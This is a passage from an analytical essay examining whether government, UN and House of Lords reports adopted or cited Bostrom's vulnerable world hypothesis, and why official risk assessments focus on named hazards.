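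The National Intelligence Council, which produces long-range forecasts for the American government, first described existential risk in its *Global Trends* series in 2021. Willis and colleagues quote its analysts as writing that technology plays a role in both generating and mitigating such risks. Unlike the RAND assessment, this is the government's own work. The statement is consistent with the image of an urn that holds both protective and dangerous inventions, but it is far too general to trace to Bostrom.

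### United Nations reports

The closest parallel at the United Nations is UNDRR's *Existential risk and rapid technological change*, a 2023 study on biotechnology and AI. According to its summary, the risks of new technologies are no longer small compared with their benefits, and faster change makes it harder for governance to keep up. In terms of Bostrom's image, the balls coming out of the urn are getting darker. Bostrom calls it an open question whether his hypothesis is true, whereas UNDRR goes further and sees growing evidence that an existential catastrophe is "increasingly likely".

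UNDRR's *Hazards with escalation potential*, published jointly with the International Science Council and two research institutes, is closer to Bostrom in method. The researchers reviewed the literature and consulted experts to find what the worst hazards have in common. Two shared characteristics are that they can affect several systems at once and that they bypass established ways of responding. A government could prepare for a hazard with these characteristics before knowing what it would be, which is also the aim of Bostrom's general protection. His measures would mainly prevent people and states from using a dangerous invention, whereas much disaster planning aims to limit the damage.

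UNDP's 2020 Human Development Report included *Existential risks to humanity* (Ord, 2020), a signed contribution by the philosopher Toby Ord, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford. Bostrom thanks Ord for help with the vulnerable world paper. But the contribution gives Ord's own opinion, and publishing it does not commit UNDP or the UN's member governments to that opinion.

### The House of Lords inquiry

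The House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British Parliament, appointed a committee on risk assessment and risk planning in October 2020. The committee received 99 pieces of written evidence and heard 85 witnesses over 29 sessions, according to CSIC, a Cambridge engineering centre whose founding head sat on the committee. The committee published its report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, in December 2021, and the government later replied.

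People who study existential risk were unusually involved in this inquiry. Martin Rees, the astronomer who founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, sat on the committee, as did Des Browne, an affiliate of the centre. Two of the centre's staff gave oral evidence, one on biosecurity and the other on technological risk. Piers Millett of Bostrom's institute was a witness at the second session (House of Lords, *Risk Assessment and Risk Planning*, 2020).

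The centre also sent written evidence, led by Shahar Avin. *Submission of Evidence to The House of Lords Select Committee* defined extreme risks and emphasized their systemic nature, political and environmental context, and relation to global justice. Avin's co-authors included Matthijs Maas, whom Bostrom thanks in his paper, and Tom Hobson, who criticized the hypothesis with Olaf Corry two years later. The submission's themes are closer to Hobson's concerns than to Bostrom's.

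If one of the 99 submissions cited the hypothesis, that would be a mention by a witness. The committee would have adopted the argument only if the peers accepted it in their report, and the government only if ministers accepted it in their reply. Parliamentary committees publish evidence from people who disagree with one another, so a phrase on Parliament's website may have no official standing.

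### The people Bostrom thanks

Bostrom's acknowledgements include several people who have held influential posts. Jason Matheny had directed the American intelligence community's research agency, and later advised the Biden White House on technology and national security before heading RAND. Thomas Inglesby, of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, advised the same White House on COVID-19. Helen Toner's posts were outside government, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and on the board of OpenAI, which she left in November 2023. RAND's assessment confirms that Matheny was there in 2024. The other posts are widely reported but were not checked against official records in the December search.

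These links show that some people near the centre of American policy had a chance to absorb the argument, but not that anyone was persuaded. Bostrom thanks the whole group for "comments, discussion, and critique", and some of them may have told him he was wrong. An official who was convinced would still have had to persuade colleagues, lawyers and elected politicians.

Matheny's history is a further reason for caution. He published an article on reducing the risk of human extinction in 2007, more than a decade before the vulnerable world paper, so his interest in such dangers cannot have come from that paper. The RAND team cite his article and thank him for advice on analysing and managing global risks. If personal acquaintance were enough to bring the hypothesis into official work, it should have appeared in RAND's assessment. Matheny, the head of RAND, had discussed the paper with Bostrom,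 and the team cited six of Bostrom's other works but not this one.

### What a missing citation can show

A missing citation is usually weak evidence that an idea had no influence. Statutes don't list their sources, and ministers' speeches rarely do. Officials may pick up an idea at a seminar and forget where it came from, or leave out a source that would distract from their proposal. Some of the relevant analysis is secret. Search engines also index long documents unevenly and can miss references deep inside them.

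A failed search for citations may be only weak evidence that the paper had no influence. As a rough illustration, suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the paper influenced a certain official report, a 30 per cent chance that an influenced report would cite it, and a 50 per cent chance that a web search would find the citation. Even if the paper did influence the report, the search would find nothing 85 per cent of the time, so finding nothing should lower the estimated chance of influence only from 50 to about 46 per cent.

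RAND's assessment is different because it has a long, public reference list. If we start with a 50 per cent chance that RAND's team used the paper, and assume that a team that used it would cite it nine times out of ten, its absence from the list lowers that chance to about 9 per cent. These probabilities are invented, but there is fairly good evidence that this important commissioned study did not use the hypothesis, and very little evidence either way about most other official work.

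Some policies that resemble Bostrom's proposals, such as the American guidance on screening synthetic DNA, are older than his paper, so resemblance alone does not show that a government adopted his hypothesis.

### Explanations for the silence

The most obvious explanation is that officials avoid the paper because its surveillance conclusion is politically risky, but this explanation has the least direct evidence. A civil servant who cited the paper would risk a headline about a government department studying plans for a panopticon. The United Nations' *Global Risk Report* lists "technology-driven power concentration" as a separate global risk, which suggests that its compilers would see danger in Bostrom's remedies as well as in the inventions they are meant to control. However, no official found in the searches gave this as a reason for avoiding the paper. The RAND team cited Bostrom freely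 except for his most politically awkward work, which is consistent with this explanation but equally consistent with others.

Another possibility is that the argument is too abstract to be useful. The paper gives this some support, since Bostrom describes his discussion as "fairly abstract" and writes that his considerations need further analysis before they could yield definitive policy implications. The hypothesis is only that dangerous capabilities will arrive "at some point", whereas Congress asked for scenarios, estimates of likelihood where feasible, and a judgement of how each risk would change over the next decade.

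Official reports can include dangers whose likelihood is very uncertain. For supervolcanoes, Willis and colleagues give an annual probability of about 6.7 in 100,000 for the largest class of eruption, or 0.2 per cent over 30 years. For nuclear war this century, they report estimates from negligible to more than 80 per cent, and they describe the likelihood of an AI catastrophe as deeply uncertain. Their report has a chapter on each of the three. Unlike a black ball, each of these dangers has a name, so an agency can assign staff to it and look up the literature.

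This last explanation, that officials work from lists of specific hazards, has the best evidence. The Act left room for unknown hazards by referring to risks from the "use and development of emerging technologies". Willis and colleagues narrowed this to AI and synthetic biology, and limited their reading to the listed hazards and general frameworks for assessing risk. Such a search could easily exclude a paper about inventions that nobody has identified, whatever the researchers thought of surveillance. They acknowledge the gap at the end of their summary by mentioning other risks "lurking in the shadows of society's collective ignorance", which is the closest the summary comes to Bostrom's urn.

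Other bodies also focus on specific risks. The Science Media Centre's *Preparing for Extreme Risks* describes the scope of the Lords inquiry by naming pandemics, biological threats, climate change and space weather, and the *Global Risk Report* is organized around entries such as "new pandemic" and "biorisks". They do this out of habit, not because they have decided to reject the hypothesis. There are also good reasons for the habit, since a health ministry can stockpile influenza vaccines but cannot stockpile anything against an unspecified discovery.

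A government's risk list can name the right threat and still badly underestimate it. When the House of Lords (2023) debated its committee's report, the peer who opened the debate recalled that the government had ranked a pandemic among its highest-priority security risks. But planners had expected influenza, and had advised that a coronavirus might cause up to 100 deaths in the country. By the time of the debate, COVID-19 had caused some 211,000, about 2,000 times as many. This error is an argument for preparations that do not depend on predicting the particular threat, such as clean indoor air and spare hospital capacity. A government can make these preparations without taking a view on whether the urn contains a black ball.
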